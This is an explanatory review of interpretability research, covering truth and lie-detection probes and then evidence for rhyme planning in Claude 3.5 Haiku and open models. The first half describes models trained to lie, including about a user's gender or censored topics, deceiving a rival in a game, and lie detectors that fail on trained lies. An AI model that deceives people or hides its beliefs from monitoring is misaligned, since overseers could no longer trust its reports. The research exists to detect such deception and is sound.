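In the small transformers, the "true" attribute is just the one that most often follows a subject in training. If larger models work similarly, teaching one a falsehood should make a probe classify that falsehood as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried this with 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news events to an inverse cube law of gravity instead of an inverse square one. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, set in a world where it was true. They then fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3.3 70B on those documents mixed with ordinary web pages.

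One version of the model learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Models trained this way generally used their new facts in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and held to them even after a warning that their recent training had included something false. Models that were instead given a persuasive prompt asserting the fact also used it, but they often dropped it when challenged.

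Slocum and colleagues trained probes on unrelated true and false quiz answers and applied them to the implanted facts. The probes usually rated the implanted claim true and the correct one false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. This is good evidence that the probes follow what a model has learned rather than what is true. The result doesn't distinguish truth from common belief, because people in the documents' imaginary world also accept the false fact. The probes also gave much the same result for the prompted models, so they don't measure how firmly a model holds a claim.

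Slocum and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether any linear probe could tell implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 facts that they had not implanted. They repeatedly trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. The probe caught most of the falsehoods, but it missed those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The difference it detected may not reflect disbelief, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words for surprise and the probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text is.

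Such a belief can be inconsistent across tasks. In the gravity example, the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

Fine-tuning might also change a probe's output without changing what the model treats as true. *Social Priors* (2026) checked for this with a truth direction fitted once on the original Qwen3-32B. In 15 versions fine-tuned on descriptions of different worlds, this direction still separated unrelated true and false statements with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00. In all 12 cases that allowed the test, negating claims from the model's own training world lowered their scores, while negating claims from the other worlds raised them.

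### Lies that require a known belief

Most of this research defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Suppose researchers train a model to say that the sky is green. The model is lying if it still believes that the sky is blue. But it may have come to believe that the sky is green, as Slocum and colleagues' results suggest it could, or it may say so as a reflex. A detector that reports no lie is wrong only in the first case, so researchers can't score it without separate evidence of what the model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that this is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that they can identify in some other way.

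Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then trained 13 models of their own from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out reasoning before they answer. One type assumes that the user is a woman and mentions this in its reasoning, but denies knowing the user's gender when the user asks.

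Because the training examples included the reasoning, the model might have learned to recite the belief without holding it. So Cooney and colleagues set new tasks where the belief mattered but was not mentioned. For example, the model should use the feminine form of the verb when translating "I went to the bakery" into French. Models trained to assume a gender acted on that assumption in 60% of these tasks when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. A model could complete some of the tasks without using the belief, so even a model that held it firmly would not score 100%.

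They tested four detectors. Two were activation probes, one from earlier work and a new one that reads the activation where the model answers "did you lie?". The third used the model's yes-or-no probabilities on 50 unrelated questions, and the fourth was a separate language model that read the reasoning and the answer. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four worked better on more capable models when prompts induced the lying. The rank correlations with capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

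The table compares prompted lying with trained lying for the three detectors that do not read the reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
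| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probes' AUROC fell less than a balanced accuracy near 0.5 would suggest. Lies still tended to score higher than honest answers, but the cut-off, which Cooney and colleagues had set using ordinary chat replies, was often misplaced. Cooney and colleagues also prompted models without the fine-tuning to behave like the gender models. The earlier probe and the unrelated questions did badly even then, so training cannot be the main cause of their failure on this behaviour. The "did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85, so fine-tuning is the likely cause of its failure on the trained models. The detector based on the models' reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

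Probes can sometimes detect lies that come from training. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Qwen3 models, which their developers had trained to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. The models often state falsehoods about these subjects but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they know the facts. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements detected the falsehoods about as well as the models did when asked to classify their own answers, a level close to what an uncensored model could achieve. The falsehoods were about the outside world, like the statements used to train the probes, whereas Cooney and colleagues' models lied about themselves, which may explain much of the difference in results.

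Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried to train better lie detectors without reading activations. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer "did you lie?" with a single letter. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on new types, barely better than prompting a model without this training. The result shows that a model can learn to report the types of lie it was trained on without getting much better at reporting others, but it provides little evidence about whether the model's activations represent truth.

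Lies are also hard to label correctly. Hopkins and colleagues asked each question neutrally to establish what the model believed, then looked for a contradictory answer under pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with full information, it changed about a quarter of the labels. Some cases may not have involved a lie at all. For example, a model that chooses an answer because a star is printed beside it, then gives another reason, may not have access to the real cause.

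Truth probes track whether a statement is false, so they can miss deception that uses true but misleading statements, as Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*.

### Whether the probe or the representation fails

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which it would be a mistake to conclude that a deceptive model has hidden or lost the truth just because a probe scores far below chance on it. The prompt gives the model a secret digit, 0 or 1, and tells it to report the digit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true digit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be reading either one. If it reads the expected answer, it will give the wrong digit in every rival conversation.

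Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to the rival every time. A probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on the rival ones, while a probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations. The first probe's score was therefore no evidence that the information was gone. However, the second probe had more training data and may only have been detecting a copy of the digit from the prompt, so its score does not show that the model believed anything.

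Retraining a probe for each condition carries a similar risk. On the rival conversations in Llama-3.1-8B, a probe retrained for one version of the instructions scored 0.080, while a probe trained on another version and left unchanged scored 0.986. Cooney and colleagues retrained their detectors for every model, so their figures alone don't show whether a change came from what the model represents or from what the probe learned.

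von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such confusions in eight existing probes. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, some as an ordinary assistant and some in roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many probes failed to pick out the false answers, especially when the true and false ones both followed the same role-play instructions. One follow-up test asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is correct but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it, and a probe that tracks obedience will prefer the second. Every one of the eight probes failed at least one of three tests of this kind. A new linear probe, whose training data included correct answers that broke instructions, passed all three.

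Here "false" means contrary to what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie. Someone who thinks a model's beliefs change with its role would say the flat-earther is sincere. The new probe's success doesn't refute that view, but it shows that information about the assistant's answer remains available during the role-play.

These two studies suggest that many of the failures were due to the particular probes rather than a lack of truth representations, because probes trained on better data recovered the information from the same models. This explanation is weaker for Cooney and colleagues' models trained to lie and for the three-operation equations, where even probes trained for the purpose did poorly. In those cases the information may be missing, or it may take a form that a linear probe at one layer cannot detect. The failures to transfer also count against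 the stronger claim that a model uses one truth direction for every subject.

Of the four questions, the research on truth best answers whether the information is present, at least for simple factual statements. Models' verdicts and sentence endings give some evidence that they use this information, but the interventions may have changed a representation of plausibility rather than truth. It is still unclear whether the information functions as a belief. It tracks what a model has learned, as a belief should, but the standard probes also responded to claims that a prompt had just introduced and that the model soon abandoned. The findings extend to many topics and models, but not reliably to long conversations, multi-step problems or lies that models were trained to tell.

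## 2025: Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses rhyme words before writing the line

Researchers who want to know whether a model plans have to look inside it for information about text it has not yet written. In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported finding such information in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they asked the model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

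Claude 3.5 Haiku could have written this line in two ways. It might have chosen each word to make sense after the ones before and looked for a rhyme only at the end. The last word then had to rhyme with "grab it" and name something that could starve, and "rabbit" does both. Or it might have picked "rabbit" before writing "His" and then composed a line that led up to it.

The finished couplet could come from a model that planned its rhyme or from one that improvised it. The words "like a starving" prepare the reader for an animal, as one would expect if the model was heading for "rabbit", but a line about hunger could easily contain them anyway. Collecting more couplets would help only a little. A model that improvises should sometimes reach the last word and have no rhyme that makes sense, but a good improviser could avoid this by keeping its lines open-ended. A model that plans could also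 fail, by picking a word it couldn't lead up to.

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) explain why training a model to predict the next token can also lead it to plan. When a model predicts a token, attention lets it draw on the activations at earlier tokens. Training therefore adjusts the computation at each position partly to improve later predictions, and this can favour preparing information that is useful only for later tokens.

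### Decoding words that come later

Researchers already knew that activations contain some information about words several steps ahead. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the open model GPT-J-6B predicts "New" and then "York". In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether the activation at "in" already carries information about "York". They copied one such activation at a time into a run on an unrelated prompt, optimised to bring out later words. With activations from the middle layers, the new run matched the model's original choice for the token after next more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only how often one token follows another. Accuracy was 95% where the model was at least 90% confident of its next token, and 26% where it was less than 30% confident.

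This is not enough to show planning. To predict "New", the model has to represent where the arena is, and the same information predicts "York". Wu and colleagues call such by-products breadcrumbs. They contrast breadcrumbs with pre-caching, in which a model computes something that is irrelevant to the next token but helps predict a later one.

To measure pre-caching, they trained some models "myopically", so that training adjusted the computation at each position only to improve the prediction made there. They first tried this on an artificial task. The network receives a series of numbers, and at randomly chosen positions it has to output

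sin(10a) + sin(10b) + sin(10c) + …

where a, b, c and so on are the ten previous numbers. At the other positions it only has to repeat the current number. A two-layer network has little room to work out ten sines at once, so it does much better if it calculates each one when the number arrives and saves it for later. In four versions of the task, ordinary training brought the error down to between 0.003 and 0.096, while myopic training left it between 0.97 and 1.26. A network that always answered zero would have scored 1.26.

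Transformers can therefore learn to pre-cache when a task demands it. On ordinary text, however, small models such as GPT-2 performed only slightly worse with myopic training, so their predictions of later tokens seemed to rely mostly on breadcrumbs. The gap grew with model size and was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also found evidence for breadcrumbs in Google's Gemma 2. A linear predictor of tokens up to five positions ahead relied less on a feature the more that feature resembled pre-caching.

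These results are averages over ordinary text, where a model may rarely need to prepare for one particular word. Verse is a better test because the rhyme restricts the end of a line long before the model gets there. Lindsey and colleagues also mention a chess-playing network in which representations of good future moves influence the current move, and a finding that the line break between two paragraphs carries information about the second paragraph's topic. But none of this earlier work showed a large language model choosing a later word and using it to select the words in between.

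### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues used a more exploratory method than probing, which would have required them to guess in advance that "rabbit" was worth looking for. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), explains in detail how to break a model's activity on one prompt into recognisable features and trace which of them influenced which.

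A model's own neurons make poor building blocks for this because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The first step is therefore to train a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the model's MLP layers using features that are easier to interpret. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer:

feature activation = JumpReLU(weights · residual stream)

JumpReLU turns any value below a threshold into zero, so most features are inactive on any given token. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the imitated MLP output at its own layer and at every later one. Training minimises

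loss = Σ |imitated output − real output|² + penalty for active features

where the sum runs over the layers. The first term makes the imitation accurate, and the second keeps the number of active features small. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token. Researchers then name a feature by reading passages that activate it and checking which output tokens it promotes. A "rabbit" feature is one that, in their judgement, stands for rabbits or the word "rabbit".

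The Haiku transcoder imitated the model's MLPs imperfectly, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also replaced all the MLPs of a smaller, 18-layer model with a transcoder. The resulting network chose the same next token as the original on only half the test prompts, though they had left out the easiest ones.

To study a single prompt, they construct a more exact copy. They run the real model and record how much each token attends to each earlier one, the factors by which the model rescales its activations, and the gap between the real and the imitated MLP outputs. In the copy, the attention patterns and scaling factors stay frozen at the recorded values, and the gaps go back in as "error nodes". The copy now reproduces the model's activations and output exactly for that prompt. Freezing also makes the direct effect of one feature on another a matter of multiplication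 and addition, so that

input to a feature = Σ (activation of each source × its weight)

Suppose a "rabbit" feature has a threshold of 1.5 and three sources. A rhyme feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, a "carrot" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4, and an error node adds 0.3. The total is

(4 × 0.5) + (2 × 0.4) + 0.3 = 3.1

so the feature is active. An attribution graph would show arrows of strength 2.0, 0.8 and 0.3 leading to it. It would also imply a prediction. Without the rhyme feature the total would be 1.1, which is below the threshold, so switching off that feature should also silence "rabbit".

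The full graph connects the prompt's tokens, the active features and the error nodes to the possible output tokens, and can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. A pruning program typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, which cuts the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. The researchers then group related features by hand.

### Why a graph is only a hypothesis

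The copy matches the model exactly because the researchers added its errors back in, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark". Using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a graph with a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but it may hide a process in the real model in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen one another from layer to layer.

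A different problem is that error nodes influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so researchers cannot trace a computation back past them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace how the model came to refuse.

Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to that token. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature marking text that follows "(B)", but did not show how the model had picked out 1945. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to cover attention patterns.

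For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing features in Haiku itself. They named and grouped the features before measuring the effects. Their method of intervening automatically produces some of the effects on other features, so they give the most weight to changes in what the model writes.

### Tracing "rabbit" back to the line break

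Lindsey and colleagues "set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead", according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). If they had been right, the graph for the last word should have contained two separate paths, one for sound and one for sense, that met only when the model was about to write "rabbit".

Much of the important activity was at the line break, a token with its own activations, before the second line began. Features on "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for rhymes with sounds like "eet", "it" and "et". These activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The features for these candidates at the line break then fed into features at the end of the second line that promote the word "rabbit". The full graph also contained features for words with an "ab" sound, which "grab", "rabbit" and "habit" share.

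The "habit" feature is stronger evidence of rhyme planning than the "rabbit" feature, which could be active at the line break just because the first line is about a carrot. "Habit" has no special connection with carrots. Both words rhyme with "grab it", and the graph shows the rhyme features activating both.

The researchers next made a graph for the word "like", in the middle of the second line. It contained the same "rabbit" features, which promoted a group of features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". A comparison is a natural way to bring a rabbit into a line about a man's hunger. The represented ending therefore seemed to affect the choice of words before it.

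In forward planning, the model represents a word before reaching it, and that representation causes it to produce the word. In backward planning, the model also uses the representation to choose the words in between. A model could plan forward without planning backward if it stored "rabbit" at the line break, wrote the next few words without using it, and retrieved it at the end.

### Changing the planned word

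Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break made the model end the line with "habit", the other candidate in the graph. The model also replaced "like" with wording that suited the new ending. When the researchers instead injected a feature for "green", found while studying another poem, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green".

The second result is harder to reconcile with improvisation, because "green" does not rhyme with "grab it". If the model chose its rhyme only on reaching the last word, it would still have picked a word like "rabbit" or "habit" to match the first line. Because it ended on "green", the result suggests that it relied on the word represented at the line break and did not work out the rhyme again at the end.

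Lindsey and colleagues also tried the intervention at one token after another, each time suppressing "rabbit" and "habit", adding "green", and measuring the probability of a different final word. Only the intervention at the line break had any effect, which makes it the planning site, where changing the represented plan changes what the model writes next. This is evidence against the idea that adding "green" works merely by putting the colour into the model's activations, because we would then expect some effect at other positions too.

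The contrast between positions may be sharper than it would be in normal operation. The companion paper's experiments keep attention patterns fixed at their original values during an intervention. If this test did the same, the last token would have kept reading from the line break, and the model could not have attended to a "green" added at another position. The test would still show that the model normally gets the planned word from the line break, but it would be weaker evidence that a plan could not work from elsewhere.

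To test whether a plan shapes the whole line, the researchers repeated the interventions and had the model rewrite the second line from the start, taking 500 samples for each experiment. The structure of the line changed to suit the new ending. They then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The first line of one poem described boxes of books that delight a reader, and the original second line ended in "might". With "green" injected, the second line became "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green".

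That line is good evidence of backward planning because the words before "green" changed to fit it. If the injected feature had affected only the final word, the model would have written its original line and put "green" at the end, whether or not it made sense. With "rabbit" injected, another published line ends in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent partly the animal and not only the word and its sound.

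All these interventions push the model into unusual states, which could activate dormant pathways. Transcoder features are never negative, but the study suppressed them by steering in the negative direction. It also injected features taken from different texts. Still, an accidental pathway seems unlikely to produce grammatical lines that lead up to the chosen word in most of a random sample of poems. The concern also applies less to the "habit" result, because the model had activated that candidate by itself.

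### Selected poems in one closed model

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some of the words, or that the model may not always plan. The 70% success rate with injected words does little to decide between these explanations, because a model that planned half its rhymes and improvised the rest could still follow an injected word most of the time. Injection shows that the model can follow a plan placed at the line break, but evidence that it makes its own plans has to come from features it activates by itself.

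The rabbit couplet is also a selected example. The researchers estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases, including those on arithmetic and reasoning, from these successes. They describe the cases as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in certain contexts but not how common it is. They believe that even in the successful cases they have captured only a small fraction of what the model does. They did not preregister their predictions or compare methods blind. However, they expected the opposite result, which makes it less likely that they read planning into an ambiguous graph.

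The study tested only Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are not public, so researchers outside Anthropic could not repeat the interventions or check whether the "rabbit" features were labeled correctly. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a version of the method for open-weight models, which allowed others to look for planning in those models.

The method also takes a lot of work. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that it took a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only a few dozen words. Anthropic (2026), introducing a technique for turning activations into readable text, described the output of the older tools, including attribution graphs, as complex objects that trained researchers still had to interpret carefully. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted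 its focus away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. His reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour by current models and a concern that more capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down. The team now concentrates on research likely to improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring activations for misbehaviour that the models do not mention in their written reasoning.

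To show that Haiku planned "rabbit" in this couplet, the researchers had to show that it represented the word before starting the line and that this representation affected what it wrote. They did not need a complete account of the model. The graph supports the first point, and the interventions on Haiku itself support the second without assuming that the graph is complete. The obvious alternative explanations fit the evidence poorly, since improvisation does not explain why a change at the line break can override the rhyme, and a general association between carrots and rabbits does not explain "habit".

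On the study's evidence, forward planning in the rabbit couplet is settled if "planning" means only representing a later word early and using that representation to produce the word. The change at "like" and the rewritten lines also give good support for backward planning in the same couplet. Lindsey and colleagues make a somewhat stronger claim, that the model considers several possible endings and does not simply predict its own output. The two candidates at the line break fit this claim, but they would also fit a prediction that splits its probability between two words. The experiments show that the model uses the candidates, but not that it compares them in any further sense.

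The study leaves much more doubt about how often Haiku plans. It does not establish that the model plans most of its rhymes, or that it plans when writing prose, which doesn't have to rhyme. Because the study examined only one model, it also cannot show whether others write verse the same way.

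## 2026: Tests of rhyme planning in open models

Anthropic's evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes came from a model that outsiders could not examine. Several groups have since looked for rhyme planning in open models, whose weights anyone can download and change. One group called planning "a universal mechanism", while another found that even the larger models it tested seldom plan far ahead. They reached these different conclusions even though they tested some of the same model families.

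### What counts as planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say that a model plans only if its early representation of a word leads it to write both that word (forward planning) and a context that suits it (backward planning). For example, when a model reads "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would probably have written "is" whatever the capital was.

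Under this definition, reading a future word from the activations with a probe isn't enough to show planning. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of the coming numbers because the current number determines them all, but the model can keep adding 2 without a plan.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested a less artificial task, asking models to continue a children's story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. In some models, a probe at the end of the prompt could predict fairly well which of four common animals would appear, and earlier researchers had treated results like this as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models switched to the other animal less than 10% of the time. The models could still have worked out the animal from the rest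 of the prompt, so the test shows only that they did not depend on this position. But the sentences also suggest that little planning was necessary. One introduces "a small, curious fox", and "small, curious" could describe many other animals.

Other groups define planning differently. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) requires only that forward planning involve a representation that encodes *properties* of a later word, such as its rhyme sound. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) is stricter. It requires a feature that promotes one particular later word, and suppressing that feature must change the next token, change at least one word in between and remove the later word.

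By that standard, Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, does not plan the couplet that became the well-known example of planning in Claude. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step. A model like this could still count as planning under the looser definition if it carried the sound of "grab it" forward.

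### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun, so the sentence is a very short test of backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen gave 458 such descriptions to five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five usually wrote "a" when it was correct. Only the largest model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the two smallest never wrote "an" in those cases.

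The small models sometimes chose the wrong word even when they could produce the correct word after it. In a similar task, they had to complete sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which calls for "is 1". They wrote "are" followed by the correct number, as in "there are 1 dog".

Using transcoders, Hanna and Ameisen found that the 14-billion-parameter model has features for "accountant" that are active before it writes the article. These activate other features that promote "an". When they switched off such features in examples that a model had got right, "an" became less likely. Multiplying the features' activations by five in examples that a model had got wrong made "an" more likely, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change made much difference when the answer was "a", which the models write by default.

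Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether boosting the vector for "accountant" promotes "an" directly, without any step from noun to article. This could happen if the vector resembles the one that makes the model output "an". When they repeated the interventions with all the other features frozen, the effects were much weaker and boosting hurt as often as it helped, so most of the original effect must have passed through the features in between. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word, but that explanation is less plausible for "is 1 dog left".

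This is good evidence of backward planning, but only one word ahead. The evidence also varies by task. The same models had few features for the upcoming noun when they chose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", and interventions on those features had little effect. In Chinese, where the noun determines which measure word comes before it, replacing the planned noun produced the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases, though the test used only ten sentences.

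Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in question answering. At the end of a question, they steered 23 models from one answer towards another, for example from "elephant" to "whale", and the models shifted from "an" towards "a" before writing the noun. They also asked Gemma-3-27B how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost. Steering the model from the correct answer, 3, towards "1" made it write "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they instead added "is" to the prompt, it never wrote "1", so the verb alone did not cause the wrong number. However, across the ten test questions with the answer 3, steering changed the verb only 9.4% of the time, so the keys question accounts for nearly the whole effect.

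### Couplets in Qwen3

A rhyme is a harder test because it comes several words later. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines on 43 topics and had each Qwen3 model write the second line. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. They then made attribution graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model.

In the larger models, the graphs show little planning at the start of the second line. For example, after "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". About halfway through the second line, features that respond near the end of a line of verse became active. They made the model attend to the end of the first line and carry over its "-ayed" sound, which eventually led to "laid".

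Interventions support this account. Suppressing the near-end features reduced rhyming to below 20% in all but the smallest model, on couplets where the models had always rhymed before. Boosting them made the models rhyme more than two tokens early, and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". The model retrieves the rhyme sound from the end of the first line only when it is nearly time to rhyme, which is much closer to improvisation than to what Claude seemed to do with "rabbit".

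Hanna and Ameisen next suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those from another couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The second line's earlier words also changed, by more than random sampling would explain.

Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the new words suited the new rhyme. They removed the last word from the original second line and from the steered one, and had the models finish both while steering them towards the new rhyme. If the models had composed the steered line to lead up to that rhyme, the rhyme should have been more likely after that line, but it was about equally likely after either. Without steering, the models finished the steered line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the Qwen3 models plan forward in couplets but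 show no strong sign of backward planning.

The models showed hints of planning over short phrases. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Boosting such features midway through ordinary stories produced phrases such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the boosted feature's word, led up to it and made sense.

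### Steering 23 models towards a new rhyme

Maar and colleagues wanted a method that did not need transcoders, which take a lot of compute to train. They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night", and used 85 to calculate average activations and 20 for testing. To steer the model toward a new rhyme, they added 1.5 times the difference between the new and old rhyme families' averages at a single token near the end of the first line.

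They tried this in 23 versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all of them. The new rhyme usually appeared about as often as the model rhymed without steering, except in two models that were already poor at rhyming. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma-2-9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

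"Golden" leads naturally to "light", and Maar and colleagues devised a regeneration test to measure such effects. They delete the first line and the last word of the second, leaving only "Soaring above bathed in a golden", and have the model predict the next word. The remaining text gives no line to rhyme with. If the model still picks a word from the "-ight" family more often than chance, the other words in the line must be leading to it. They estimated chance from how often other rhyme families turned up.

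All 23 models beat chance on lines written without steering. That result alone is fairly weak evidence of rhyme planning, because the second line of a couplet usually continues the subject of the first. A line ending in "night" may well lead to one about stars, which could naturally end in "bright" even if the writer weren't thinking about rhyme. The steered lines are better evidence, because the first line stayed the same and the second still led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to theirs. The steering vector could still have introduced some of the subject matter, since lines ending in "night", "light" and "bright" differ from lines ending in "wing" and "king" in more than sound.

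In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues also traced how the rhyme affects the words before it. One of their couplets begins "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". After "And stood for years, enduring", the model prefers "every trick", but steering towards "-ain" makes it prefer "sun and rain". They measured the preference as the logit of the first token of the steered phrase minus that of the unsteered one. It was −2.6 without steering and 5.48 with it. They then left the model unsteered but gave two attention heads the outputs they would have had under steering, which produced a difference of 4.61. The two heads therefore recovered

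(4.61 − (−2.6)) / (5.48 − (−2.6)) = 7.21 / 8.08 = 0.89

or 89% of the effect. In three other couplets the figure was 59%, 66% and 93%. Four couplets are not many, but they show the model choosing "sun" because of a rhyme that comes two words later. The two heads attend to the last word and the line break of the first line throughout the second, but they usually matter only towards its end, much as in the Qwen3 circuit.

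### Information at the line break

In Claude, the intervention worked only at the line break. Maar and colleagues could steer strongly from the line break only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui investigated whether other models lack information about the rhyme there, or have it and don't use it.

Ma and Rui trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 more. The rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary text, a probe predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency, but in couplets a probe predicted the rhyme word much better than that. To see whether the information was concentrated at the line break, Ma and Rui subtracted the accuracy of a probe at the first token of the second line from the accuracy of the probe at the line break. The largest gap in any layer rose from 0.11 in Gemma-3-1B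 to 0.38 in Gemma-3-27B. It was also clearly above zero in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but not in the smaller models of those families.

Information could build up at the line break just because that position attends to the word before it, even if the model never uses the information. So Ma and Rui patched activations between prompts. One pair of first lines ended in "a sudden sense of fright" and "a sudden sense of fear". If activations from the "fear" prompt make the model finish the "fright" couplet with "hoped that someone would appear", the model uses the patched information. The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they patched all layers at one position.

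| Model | Patching the last word of line one | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In each of the ten other models tested, patching the line break switched the rhyme at most 7% of the time. Being able to decode the rhyme at a position is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it there.

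Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time shows how it differs from the other models. In the early layers, patching the last word redirects the rhyme. Around layer 30 this stops working and patching the line break starts to work, switching the rhyme 63% of the time at its peak in layer 33 (95% interval 48% to 78%). Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 seem to carry the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. When Ma and Rui changed the last word and let the change reach the line break only through these heads, the rhyme switched 57% of the time, which is 90% of the peak rate. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. The interval is wide because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but a separate steering test with far more data gave the same pattern.

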